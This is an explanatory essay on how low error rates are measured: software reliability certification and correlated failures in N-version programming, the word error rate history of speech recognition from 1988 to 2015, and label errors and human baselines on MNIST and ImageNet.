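Aviation regulators had already accepted that they could not measure the failure rate of software. Their guidelines set out good practice for writing, checking and documenting it, but set no numerical target. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that regulators required a very low failure rate and then, because nobody could prove that software met it, adopted "some other, insufficient method of certification". *Design for validation* quotes Brian Perry, a British aviation official, admitting that his authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified.

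Good practice surely helps, but it is hard to say by how much. If a development method has produced ten sufficiently reliable systems out of ten, and we knew nothing about the method beforehand, there is still a 1/12 chance (about 8%) that the next system will not be reliable enough. In practice nobody even knows that the first ten met a target of 10⁻⁹. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still did not agree on what failure rate results from following the practices for a given safety integrity level.

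A formal proof shows mathematically that a program matches its specification for every input, so it doesn't depend on how many tests engineers can run. However, the proof may contain a mistake, or the specification may describe the world wrongly. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false. They suggested treating proofs and good practice as evidence that a program has no faults at all. If engineers could justifiably be 99.9% sure of that, the chance of the program ever failing through a fault of its own would be at most 0.1%, but that level of confidence is hard to justify.

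Operating history can eventually show very low failure rates, because thousands of copies in daily use build up far more hours than any laboratory test. Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met their limit of three minutes out of service a year until a large outage in January 1990. But this evidence comes after people have begun to depend on the system, and it is weaker for a new version or a new setting.

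Engineers can also design the surrounding system so that the software need not be that reliable. British nuclear guidelines of the time did not allow claims of a failure rate better than 1 in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, and plants relied on separate safety mechanisms for the rest of the reliability they needed. By the rule of three, 30,000 realistic tests without a failure would support a claim of 1 in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini later objected to readers who treated such figures as a universal limit on what can be shown. By 2011, faster computers had made much longer tests possible, but more of the doubt then concerned the simulator and the program that checks the answers.

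### Programs that fail together

Redundancy seems to offer a way around the limits of testing. Suppose three teams write separate programs from the same specification, and the system acts on the majority answer. If each program fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two or more will fail on the same run about three times in a trillion (3p², where p is each program's failure rate). Butler and Finelli calculated that, at one run per second, the system would have about a 10⁻⁸ chance of failing in an hour. Testing could establish each program's failure rate, and the system's much lower rate could be calculated from those.

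Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and every program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more test cases and compared the results with those of a program that had already undergone several million tests.

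Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Four of the programmers had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, but the results can differ when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is 0.

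*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that voting still helped: groups of three programs failed in 0.004% of cases on average, about 17 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the groups would have failed only about once in a million cases, instead of 40 times.

The critics, mainly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students, blamed the result on casual programming methods and inadequate testing. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. They also cited a NASA study of 20 programs, written by a method closer to the one the critics favoured, which also found that failures were not independent. Knight and Leveson's result is therefore unlikely to have come from how they ran their experiment,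 but neither study shows how strong the dependence would be in other software.

Littlewood and Strigini explain how programs written by teams that never communicate can still fail on the same inputs. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one program fails on an input, that input is probably difficult and another program is more likely to fail on it too. Similarly, several people may misread the same badly written digit.

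Testers also cannot rule out shared failures at the rates that matter. Butler and Finelli describe programs that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no shared failure, and an engineer who assumed the programs failed independently would then estimate the system's failure rate at 3 in 100 million hours, over 300 times too low. The question has become practical again because, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes, language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program, though different models also share errors.

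### Safety standards for AI

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults in systems at safety integrity level 2 or above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, is more permissive. It divides AI into three classes: AI that engineers can assess under existing safety standards, AI that needs additional methods, and AI for which no adequate methods are known. It does not provide a way to demonstrate a failure rate like 10⁻⁹ by testing. One design it discusses uses a simpler, conventional system that supervises the AI and can take over. Engineers can test the supervisor much more thoroughly than the AI, but they still need evidence that it will not fail in the same situations.

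## The speech recognition error curve, 1988–2015

Speech recognisers of the late 1980s failed so often that their builders could easily measure error rates, which safety engineers struggle to do. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded much of the work, and NIST ran regular tests in which laboratories transcribed the same recordings. NIST plotted the word error rates (WERs) on a single chart going back to 1988. *Babel Overview* (2011), a presentation by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, includes the May 2009 version of the chart, which covers many kinds of speech and marks human transcription error at 2% to 4%.

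### A ladder of harder tasks

In the early tests, people read out queries to a naval database, such as "List all cruisers and their fleet identifications", using a vocabulary of 1,000 words. *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) reports that the lowest WER on these queries fell from about 20% to 3.6% in roughly four years. NIST then moved on to sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and other business publications, at first with a limited vocabulary and later without one. By 1995 the lowest WER was 6.6% for speech read into a good microphone close to the mouth. For broadcast news, *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports a lowest WER of 13.5%, down from 16.2% the year before.

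Telephone conversations were far harder to transcribe. *Automatic Transcription of Conversational Telephone Speech* (Hain, Woodland and colleagues, 2003) gives the first published WER on Switchboard as about 78%, though the project that produced this figure was mainly about identifying topics and speakers. Lippmann cites a WER of about 67% on telephone conversations for a recogniser that was among the best of its time on *Wall Street Journal* sentences.

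The predictability of the text helps to explain why. For the naval queries, recognisers used a simple grammar that specified which words could follow which, leaving the equivalent of about 60 equally likely words at each point. Without the grammar, they had to consider all 1,000 words, and the WER rose from 3.6% to 17%. Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise* reports that when the acoustic part of a recogniser stays the same, the log-odds of an error rise roughly linearly with the unpredictability of the text.

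Unpredictable wording cannot be the whole explanation, because Switchboard conversations were no less predictable than business news by the same measure. Sound quality and speaking style also matter. On the 1995 business news test, replacing the close microphone with a cheap desktop one raised the best recogniser's WER from 6.6% to about 24%. To test speaking style, Mitch Weintraub had people hold conversations like those in Switchboard and then read aloud transcripts of what they had said. A recogniser got 52.6% of the words wrong in the conversations and 28.8% in the read versions.

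Developers also tuned each recogniser to one kind of speech, so every new task began with machines designed for an easier one.

### Machines and people in 1997

Lippmann, who worked at Lincoln Laboratory, took the lowest published machine error rate for each of several tasks and compared it with the lowest human error rate he could find for the same or similar recordings:

| Material | Machine | People |
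|---|---:|---:|
| Strings of digits (share of strings wrong) | 0.72% | 0.009% |
| Spoken letters | 5% | 1.6% |
| Naval queries | 3.6% | 0.1% |
| Words with almost no helpful context | 17% | 2% |
| Business news, close microphone | 6.6% | 0.4% |
| Newspaper sentences with loud car noise | 12.8% | 1% |
| Telephone conversation | 43% | 4% |

The machines made about three times as many errors as people on letters, 80 times as many on digit strings, and usually at least ten times as many on the rest. The comparison favours the machines because no single recogniser could have achieved all these results, but some of the human figures also make people look more accurate than they were.

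For the digits, 26 listeners first heard an artificially degraded version of more than 25,000 strings. They could replay the recordings and earned a bonus for accuracy, and on average they misheard 0.105% of the strings. Three listeners then heard the original recordings of only the 70 strings that somebody had misheard, and made two or three errors each. Dividing those errors by the total number of strings gives an error rate of 0.009%. This assumes that the listeners would have made no mistakes on the other strings, but anyone who listens to 25,000 strings will sometimes lose concentration. Even the 0.105% error rate for degraded speech is about a seventh of the machine's.

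The noisy newspaper sentences came from a study by Ebel and Picone, in which 12 college-educated adults transcribed 113 sentences with different amounts of car noise. They could listen as often as they liked. Their average WER was about 1% with or without noise. The machine's WER rose to 12.8% in the loudest noise, even after it had adapted to a sample of that noise, and exceeded 40% without adapting. Ebel and Picone also calculated a committee error rate from groups of three listeners, which was half the rate for individuals.

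For the business news, Lippmann quotes another listening study, in which 15 listeners had a WER of 1.9% individually and 0.5% in committees of three. He used the committee figures here, but the individual average for the noisy sentences. In a later account of their study, *Benchmarking Human Performance for Continuous Speech Recognition* (1996), Deshmukh, Duncan and colleagues give 1.6% and 0.4% after correcting the listeners' spelling of well-known names, and 2.2% and 0.8% before. The human baseline for one set of recordings therefore ranges from 0.4% to 2.2%, depending on whether listeners are scored individually or as a committee and whether misspelled names count as errors.

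Deshmukh and colleagues attribute many of the individual errors to inattention, and a vote can remove most of those. But as with Munson's handprint readers, voting removed fewer errors than it would have if the mistakes had been independent, so some words must have been hard for everyone. In the rare cases where all three listeners disagreed, the researchers used whichever answer was closest to the truth, which slightly favored the committees.

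The 4% for telephone conversation came from a check of existing transcripts rather than a listening test. Court reporters and temporary workers had transcribed the Switchboard calls, and linguists and speech scientists then checked more than 14,000 words of their work by listening repeatedly and voting on difficult passages. Lippmann learned the resulting error rate from a personal communication. *Transcription Problems*, a slide from ISIP, the institute where Deshmukh worked, gives an error rate of about 8% for transcripts of conversational speech, and the later measurements by Microsoft and IBM were also above 4%. None of this would have changed the conclusion in 1997, since even 8% is less than a fifth of the machine's 43%.

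Lippmann also looked at where people's advantage came from. In one experiment, listeners heard meaningless sentences such as "The cuff golf told the hold dive" and got only 2% of the inserted words wrong. The closest machine comparison is the 17% WER on naval queries without a grammar. People therefore recognised the sounds themselves far better, even without help from meaning. They did need some context in conversation. In an older study, listeners misheard about 45% of the words in 0.3-second clips, but only about 5% in two-second clips.

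### Whether small improvements would be enough

A few years before Lippmann's comparison, speech researchers had argued about this gap at a US National Academy of Sciences colloquium. Many believed that the best machines made only about ten times as many errors as people, and that steady improvements to existing methods would close the gap. Levinson (1995), in *Speech Recognition Technology*, disagreed. He compared his colleagues to astronomers who kept adding epicycles to a model with the Earth at its centre, which improved their predictions of the planets' positions but didn't explain what forces moved the planets. In his view, transcribing words was like predicting those positions. He argued that researchers should instead work on extracting the meaning of speech, and that a machine that could do that would get the words right as a by-product.

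Levinson repeated the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's warning that nobody can reach the moon by climbing a tree, even though the first few metres seem like progress. He expected improvement to be "painfully slow" at first, and thought human-level speech recognition would be everywhere in 40 to 50 years, after a scientific revolution.

Lippmann's figures support the optimists' view of the size of the gap, at least for many tasks. They also weaken Levinson's case for starting with meaning, because people can transcribe nonsense accurately. His warning about the tree is harder to assess, because an error rate can fall steadily for years under a method that will never reach human accuracy. While the rate is still falling, the curve doesn't show where it will level off.

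### The plateau of 2001

In *Rest in Peas* (2010), the writer Robert Fortner argued that speech recognition had reached its limit. He wrote that accuracy had risen through the 1990s because of faster computers and more text, then stopped at 80% in 2001, while people managed up to 98%. More data and computing power made no difference, he wrote, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had found in 2006 that the situation was unchanged. DARPA had moved its money elsewhere, and he gave 2002 as the last year NIST tested conversational speech.

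Fortner also argued that the plateau would last because sound and word statistics together do not carry enough information to identify what was said. "Recognize speech", for example, can sound just like "wreck a nice beach". Attempts to teach computers grammar and meaning had done no better. Microsoft had shelved MindNet, a program that tried to learn what words mean from dictionaries and encyclopedias.

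Roberto Pieraccini, chief technology officer of the speech company SpeechCycle, replied in a magazine article, *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*. He called accuracy figures meaningless outside a well-defined context, and said that recognisers tuned for a particular use averaged accuracy of 90% or more. He also wrote that DARPA had not abandoned the field, but had shifted after the attacks of September 2001 towards interpreting large amounts of speech and text in many languages. Gizmodo's *Speech Recognition Isn't Dead* added that Fortner had overlooked mobile phones, where voice search was already popular. Both replies show that recognisers were useful, but neither really answers the claim that accuracy on ordinary conversation had stopped improving.

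DARPA started a new programme, EARS, in 2002, when error rates on conversation were 25–30%, according to Speech Technology magazine. The programme aimed to reduce them fivefold in five years, which Woodland (2004), in *STT Overview*, translates into a cut of about 27% a year. NIST's list of its tests, *Rich Transcription Evaluation*, includes telephone conversation in 2003 and autumn 2004.

The most accurate system in the 2003 test had a WER of 20.4%, which matches Fortner's 80%. But *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program* (Chen, Kingsbury and colleagues, 2006) reports that a year later IBM's new system got 16.1% on the same recordings. A joint system from BBN and the French laboratory LIMSI went from 17.5% to 13.5% on a separate set of recordings that DARPA's programme used to track progress. Error rates were still falling substantially, by 21% and 23% in one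 year, though by a little less than the target.

More data also reduced errors. In *The 2004 BBN/LIMSI 20xRT English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*, Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues (2005) report that BBN added 1,930 hours of newly collected calls to the 370 hours it had been using. With no other major change, the WER on the 2003 test fell from 24.6% to 21.5%. Fortner was closer to the truth about diminishing returns. Hain and colleagues had found that tripling their training data from 20 hours lowered the WER by more than four percentage points, but tripling it again lowered it by only 1.6 points.

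The chart may have misled Fortner because the tests kept changing. Cambridge University had the lowest word error rate in both 2000 and 2002, at 19.3% and 23.9%. The increase doesn't necessarily mean its recogniser got worse, because the 2000 figure was for Switchboard calls, while the 2002 test also included calls from mobile phones and from a later collection, Switchboard-2. In development tests, one version of the Cambridge system got about 21% of the words wrong on the original kind of Switchboard call and about 37% on each of the other two.

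After 2004, NIST tested English speech recognition only on meetings. Fortner was therefore right that NIST had stopped measuring progress on telephone conversation, although his date was off by two years. From 2004 until 2010, there were no further official results to show whether accuracy was still improving.

### From Gaussian mixtures to deep networks

Progress on conversation does seem to have been slow in the later 2000s, and the change that sped it up again was in one component of the recogniser. Recognisers of this period cut a recording into overlapping slices, with a new one starting every hundredth of a second, and described each slice by a few dozen numbers. An acoustic model scored how well the slices matched possible speech sounds, and a language model scored how likely the words were to follow one another. The recogniser then looked for the words W that, given the recorded sound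 A, had the highest value of

P(A | W) × P(W)

The acoustic model supplies the first term and the language model supplies the second. Engineers used a hidden Markov model to connect words with slices of audio. It treats each word as a chain of short states, such as the beginning, middle and end of an "a" between a "c" and a "t".

Older systems described each state with a Gaussian mixture. The numbers for a slice define a point in a space of about 40 dimensions, and the slices belonging to one state form a cloud of points, which the mixture approximates by adding together several bell curves. One of IBM's models from 2004 had 849,000 of these curves. Each state needed enough examples of its own to fit its curves, and IBM found no benefit in using more than about 10,000 states.

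In IBM's 2015 system, one deep neural network did the same job by passing 11 consecutive slices and a description of the speaker's voice through five layers of artificial neurons to give a probability for each of 32,000 states. In *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*, Saon, Kuo and colleagues (2015) suggest that a network can handle so many states because the states all share its layers. What it learns from common sounds can help it recognise rare ones.

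The network estimates how probable each state is given the slice, whereas the recogniser needs to know how probable the slice is given the state. Bayes' rule converts one into the other, up to a factor that is the same for every state:

P(slice | state) ∝ P(state | slice) ÷ P(state)

Engineers could therefore replace the Gaussian mixtures and leave the rest of the recogniser unchanged. IBM used an older Gaussian system to label the slices it trained its networks on. This change was closer to what the optimists at the colloquium had expected than to Levinson's revolution, since the new systems were still not designed to understand the words they transcribed.

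With deep networks, several laboratories could get WERs of 12% to 14% on Switchboard using much simpler systems than before. IBM's results show how further changes added up:

| IBM system | WER on Switchboard |
|---|---:|
| One network, 262 hours of training speech | 11.9% |
| A similar network with 1,975 hours | 10.3% |
| Two kinds of network, combined and retrained | 9.3% |
| With a larger language model based on word counts | 8.8% |
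| With two further language models, one of them a neural network | 8.0% |

The second step probably overstates the effect of data a little, because the two networks also differed in other ways. IBM's Gaussian systems of 2004 were already trained on about 2,100 hours of calls, so more recordings cannot explain the improvement between 2004 and 2015. Most of it must have come from new models that learned more from a similar amount of speech, and from better language models.

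Saon and colleagues summarise twenty years of progress on conversational speech with these results:

| Year | Lowest WER | Test recordings |
|---|---:|---|
| 1995 | 43% | Switchboard calls |
| 2000 | 19.3% | Switchboard half of NIST's 2000 test |
| 2004 | 15.2% | NIST's 2004 test |
| 2015 | 8.0% | Switchboard half of NIST's 2000 test |

Only the results for 2000 and 2015 come from the same recordings, and the WER fell by 59% between them. The other half of the 2000 test consists of CallHome calls between relatives and close friends, which are harder to transcribe. NIST (2000) reports a WER of 25.4% for Cambridge on both halves together, which implies about 31% on the CallHome calls. IBM got 14.1% on those calls in 2015, so that error rate also fell by more than half. Researchers had been using these recordings for 15 years by then, and some of the gain may come from choosing methods that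 happened to suit the recordings.

### Fitting a floor to the data of 2010

Suppose that somebody in 2010 had wanted to estimate where the error rate would level off. A common choice is a curve that falls quickly at first and then flattens towards a constant c:

e(t) = c + a × exp(−kt)

Here e(t) is the WER in percent and t is the number of years since 1995. The three results available in 2010 were 43% at t = 0, 19.3% at t = 5 and 15.2% at t = 9. The first means that a = 43 − c, and the other two then give:

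(19.3 − c) ÷ (43 − c) = exp(−5k)

(15.2 − c) ÷ (43 − c) = exp(−9k)

Both equations hold when c is about 13.7 and k about 0.33, so the curve is:

e(t) = 13.7 + 29.3 × exp(−0.33t)

The curve passes through all three points and levels off at 13.7%. Its height above that level halves about every two years, so it is almost flat by 2010 and predicts an error rate of 13.7% for 2015. IBM's actual error rate that year was 8.0%.

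One possible explanation is that the results come from different test sets. If we replace IBM's 15.2% with BBN and LIMSI's 16.0% on the same 2004 test, the constant, which is the supposed floor, rises to about 15%. If we use their 13.5% on the programme's own test instead, it drops to about 10%. Changing this one result by 2.5 percentage points moves the floor by about five, but it stays above 8.0% in every case.

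A curve with no floor at all fits the original three points almost as well:

e = 43 ÷ (year − 1994)^0.45

This curve gives 43% for 1995, 19.2% for 2000 and 15.3% for 2004. For 2015 it predicts 10.9%, which is still too high but much closer to the actual rate. It would eventually fall below any error rate, however low. The data available in 2010 were not enough to tell which curve was right, and neither curve could account for a new kind of acoustic model.

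Better evidence against a floor of 13.7% had been available since 1997. If human transcribers got only about 4% of the words in such calls wrong, or even 8%, the recordings contained enough information for a much lower error rate than the fitted constant. At most, that constant described what the methods of the time could achieve.

In 2015 Saon and colleagues expected machines to reach human accuracy on Switchboard within a decade, probably with more sophisticated networks and several orders of magnitude more training data.

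## Digit and image tests that reached the limit of their labels, 1998–2021

In the mid-1990s, the best digit recognisers misread fewer than one digit in a hundred, while speech recognisers still got about two in five words wrong in telephone calls. Most of the digit results come from MNIST, a test that researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories made from the digits of the 1992 Census conference.

In *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, LeCun, Jackel and colleagues at AT&T explain why they needed the MNIST dataset. Their first test had 1,200 digits written by 12 cooperative friends, and recognisers soon got more than 99% of them right. Their second had only 2,007 test digits, taken from American postcodes, so an error rate of 3% meant 60 errors. Software had also damaged about 2% of those digits while cutting them out. NIST's collection was far larger, but its training digits were neat ones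 written by Census workers, while its test digits were written by students. The AT&T group therefore put the digits from half of the 500 students in a new training set and those from the other half in a new test set, then added workers' digits to bring each set to 60,000. They used only 10,000 of the test digits.

In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) date MNIST's creation to 1994 and its release to 1998. They found that students wrote about half of the 10,000 test digits. Only 48 Census workers wrote the other half, which is so clean that it contributes few errors.

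### From 840 errors to about ten

| System | Error rate | Errors in 10,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Linear classifier (a weighted sum of pixels for each digit) | 8.4% | 840 |
| Nearest neighbours (vote of the three most similar training images) | 2.4% | 240 |
| LeNet 1, a small convolutional network | 1.7% | 170 |
| LeNet 5, a larger one | 0.9% | 90 |
| Three LeNet 4 networks combined | 0.7% | 70 |
| Convolutional network trained on distorted copies of the digits | 0.42% | 42 |
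| Record in 2012 | 0.27% | 27 |

A convolutional network applies the same small detectors across the whole image, so it can recognise a stroke wherever it appears. The first five results are from LeCun and colleagues. *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition* (Keysers, 2007) lists the sixth, and *The MNIST Database of Handwritten Digit Images for Machine Learning Research* (Deng, 2012) gives the last. By 2020, reported error rates for ensembles of convolutional networks were near 0.1%, or about ten errors in 10,000 images.

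Keysers compared the mistakes of four good systems, built in very different ways, with error rates from 0.42% to 0.63%. Only eight digits were misread by all four, so most of the errors came from the weaknesses of each method. Keysers calculated that a vote among the four would have had an error rate of 0.35%. He also found that some images of similar digits, such as 3 and 5 or 4 and 9, could not be told apart by anyone from the image alone, so the error floor was above zero. One image that all four systems got wrong was labeled 9, and he thought we might prefer a classifier that called it a 4. He warned that further gains might come mostly from chance and from fitting the test.

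### Where the human figure of 0.2% comes from

LeCun and colleagues compared their best result with "our estimate of human performance, 0.2%", but gave no method. Keysers repeats the figure, notes that nobody had determined the human error rate for the whole test set, and cites *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance*, by Simard, Le Cun and Denker, which predates MNIST. That paper charts a human result for NIST's digits without stating who read them, how many they read or how long they took. The only human test it describes used postal digits, which two members of the group labelled with an error rate of 2.5%.

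The 0.2% estimate of human error may well be too low for someone reading at an ordinary pace. Jon Geist, NIST's only human reader, would have got about 1% of the students' digits wrong if he had tossed a coin for each one he found ambiguous. Students wrote half of the MNIST test, so even with no errors on the workers' half, his rate would have been about 0.5%. He was working fast, though, and according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), people recognise essentially all the digits in MNIST. A machine that makes 24 errors on the 10,000 test digits is worse than people if their error rate is 0.2%, but about twice as good if it is 0.5%. Neither rate comes from a proper test of people on MNIST.

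### The lost test digits

For two decades, researchers compared hundreds of methods on the same 10,000 test digits, so they may have favored methods that happened to suit those digits. Checking this required new digits from the same source, but the AT&T group had never distributed the other 50,000.

Yadav and Bottou reconstructed them. They reprocessed NIST's original images, matched the results to the known MNIST training images, and adjusted the cropping and scaling until the two sets were nearly identical. Then they ran the same procedure on the lost digits and tested a range of systems on both sets:

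| System | Usual 10,000 digits | 50,000 lost digits |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| A version of LeNet 5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Best ensemble tested | 0.24% | 0.32% |

Every system did worse on the lost digits, but their ranking hardly changed. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 swapped places, but they had differed by only four errors in 10,000. Yadav and Bottou concluded that reusing a test distorts scores, but far less than people had feared.

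Even this may overstate the effect of reuse, because all the systems were tested on the same 10,000 digits. If those digits happened to be slightly easy, every system's error rate would be too low. The error rate of nearest neighbours also rose, even though that method has almost nothing to tune.

The order holds because two systems tested on the same digits differ only on those that one reads correctly and the other doesn't. Suppose system A makes 200 errors and system B makes 170. Taken separately, each count has a margin of error of nearly 30, so the ranges overlap. But if A alone misses 40 digits and B alone misses 10, the difference of 30 is more than four times its standard error (the square root of 40 + 10, or about 7). Yadav and Bottou calculate that this conclusion would still hold at 95% confidence after about 4,500 such comparisons on the same test.

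### Fifteen wrong labels

The reconstruction kept NIST's labels, so it could not show whether those labels were right. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) checked the labels of ten well-known tests. For each test, they used a trained model's probabilities to estimate how many items were mislabelled. They then flagged that many items, starting with those where the model most strongly preferred a different class. Five online workers reviewed each flagged item (or each item in a sample, for the largest tests) and chose the given label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. If fewer than three chose the given label, it counted as an error.

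In the MNIST test set, the method flagged 100 digits and the workers rejected the labels of 15, or 0.15% of the set. For ten of these, most workers agreed with the model's suggestion. For three, they accepted neither the label nor the suggestion, and for two there was no majority. There may be other wrong labels among the 9,900 digits that the workers didn't check.

If all 15 labels are wrong and the rest are right, a perfect reader would be marked wrong on 15 digits, an error rate of 0.15%. A system with an error rate of 0.1% would have only ten errors, so it must have given the same wrong answer as the key for at least five of the 15 digits.

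Let k be the number of wrong labels it reproduces. The scorer charges it with an error for each of the other 15 − k mislabelled digits, which we can assume it read correctly. To reach ten errors in total, it must also have misread k − 5 of the correctly labelled digits. Its real mistakes are then:

k + (k − 5) = 2k − 5

Since k can be anything from 5 to 15, the system actually misread between 5 and 25 digits. A score of 0.1% is compatible with a true error rate on this test of 0.05% to 0.25%, and the perfect reader would rank below it. Even with perfect labels, chance would leave a 95% range of about 0.05% to 0.18% for ten errors in 10,000.

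A system can reproduce a test's wrong labels without ever having seen them. If a shape could be either of two digits, the system may make the same wrong choice as the labeller. Researchers who choose among many versions by test score will also favour versions that happen to match the wrong labels.

### ImageNet and its one human rival

ImageNet is a much harder test that requires a system to assign each photograph to one of 1,000 classes, including 118 breeds of dog. Its yearly competition used the top-5 error rate, which counts an answer as right if any of five guesses matches the label. Top-1 error counts only the first guess.

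The usual human figure for ImageNet, a top-5 error rate of 5.1%, comes from one person, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy. He recounts in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* that he built a web page with 13 example pictures for each class, practised on it, and labelled 1,500 test images. GoogLeNet, the winner of the 2014 competition, got 6.8% of the same images wrong. Karpathy mostly confused similar breeds of dog or did not know that a class existed, while GoogLeNet had more trouble with small objects and photographs altered by filters.

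Early in 2015, a Microsoft system reached 4.94% error and a Google system 4.8%, and researchers at both companies announced that they had passed human accuracy. But with 1,500 images, the 95% range for Karpathy's error rate runs from about 4% to 6.4%. The systems' lead of 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points was well within that uncertainty, even before allowing for differences between people. Allowing five guesses also helps a machine more than it seems to, because ImageNet has five kinds of turtle, and a system that recognizes a turtle can name all five and be marked correct.

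### Trained labellers and fresh photographs

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, spent a year on a better comparison of people and models. Many ImageNet photographs show several things, but each has only one accepted label. One wedding picture, with the gown and the groom in front, is labeled "picket fence". Three of the researchers marked as right or wrong every first guess that 72 models had made on 40,683 images, about 183,000 different answers. They wrote a 400-page guide to the classes and asked a dog-show judge about the hardest breeds. They found that 18% of the images in the standard test had more than one correct label.

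Five people then trained on other images and labelled 1,000 photographs from the standard test, mixed with 1,000 from a newer one. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, had built this newer test by following the original procedure as closely as they could. With one guess per image and any correct label accepted, the error rates were:

| | Standard test | Fresh test |
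|---|---:|---:|
| Most accurate person on the standard test | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| Median of the five people | 4.3% | 5.2% |
| Least accurate person | 8.1% | 8.9% |
| FixRes, trained on a billion Instagram images | 4.5% | 10.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 15.8% | 24.3% |

FixRes was about as good as the median person on the standard test, but it made twice as many errors on the new one, where even the least accurate person did slightly better than FixRes. People's error rates changed by less than one percentage point between the tests, so the new photographs were not noticeably harder for them.

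Recht and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the fresh test. Reuse of the standard test seems an unlikely cause, because systems with better scores on the old images had gained even more on the new ones. If researchers had merely been fitting the old test, the gains should have been smaller on the new images. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) links the drop to photographs with several valid labels. That can only be part of the explanation, because the models still lost 5 to 8 points when Shankar and colleagues accepted all the valid labels.

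This human baseline also has problems. All five labellers helped write the study and took part in a final review of the answer key. Three had already reviewed the same images, although they waited six months before the test. Familiarity with the images can't explain the best result, though, because the most accurate person on the standard test had not seen them before.

The best person and the best model differed most clearly on the 590 classes of inanimate objects. The person got less than 1% of these images wrong, while the model got about 5% wrong on the standard test and 11% on the fresh one. The photographs therefore contained enough information for much lower error rates than the models had reached.

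### How many ImageNet labels are wrong

Northcutt and colleagues flagged 5,440 of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's standard test, and online workers rejected the labels of 2,916, or 5.8% of the whole test. Experts then spent over a minute per image on a smaller sample, and rejected 16% of the labels that the method had not flagged. This raised the estimate to nearly 20%, but that figure includes images for which two labels are equally good. Weighting the experts' results by the share of flagged images gives about 9% of images with a wrong label and 9% or 10% with two valid ones.

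Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 models on the full test, but it almost reversed their ranking on the 1,428 images where workers had agreed on a different label. On those images, NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models learn the labellers' habits, including their mistakes.

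The image selection probably exaggerates this reversal. An image was included in the group only if ResNet-50's prediction differed from its label and the workers chose the prediction over the label. This favours ResNet-50, which rose from 20th to 2nd, and probably the similar ResNet-18.

Later relabelling avoids this problem. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected new human judgements for the whole test and dropped 3,163 images for which no label survived. They found that recent models had improved less when scored against the new labels than against the old ones. By then the original labels were no longer the best predictor of what people saw in the pictures.

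Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the images from scratch with seven trained annotators, who could consult models' suggestions. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of the images had several valid labels, compared with 15% to 22% in three earlier relabelling efforts. The annotators first tried to label every visible object, but the result depended on how hard each of them looked, so the team limited the task to things that people notice straight away.

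Their figures also show a model reproducing wrong labels. EVA-02, the most accurate of the ten models they tested, agreed with the original label on about 43,940 of the 48,114 images that show a valid class. It correctly classified 42,570 of the images whose original label was right, so it must have repeated the original label on at least 1,370 of the 4,150 images where that label was wrong, or about a third. Some of these errors may come from confusing similar-looking classes, such as an American sidewinder labelled as a Saharan horned viper, but EVA-02 was also trained on ImageNet's training labels. Scoring it against the new labels instead of the original ones raised its accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model.

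Selecting difficult images increases the share with wrong labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that models tend to get wrong. Of the 5,464 images that could be checked against the new labels, 32% had no correct label in the collection's answer key.

### Ambiguity, label noise and small samples

On MNIST, error rates of around 0.5% in the early 2000s were mainly due to the methods, since four systems made only eight errors in common. Below about 0.3%, the small sample became the main obstacle to ranking the best systems, because they differed by only a handful of digits. Near 0.1%, label noise became the main problem, since there were ten labels that most workers would change. Ambiguity is harder to isolate, but it probably affects a few digits in 10,000, such as the five whose labels were rejected without an agreed replacement.

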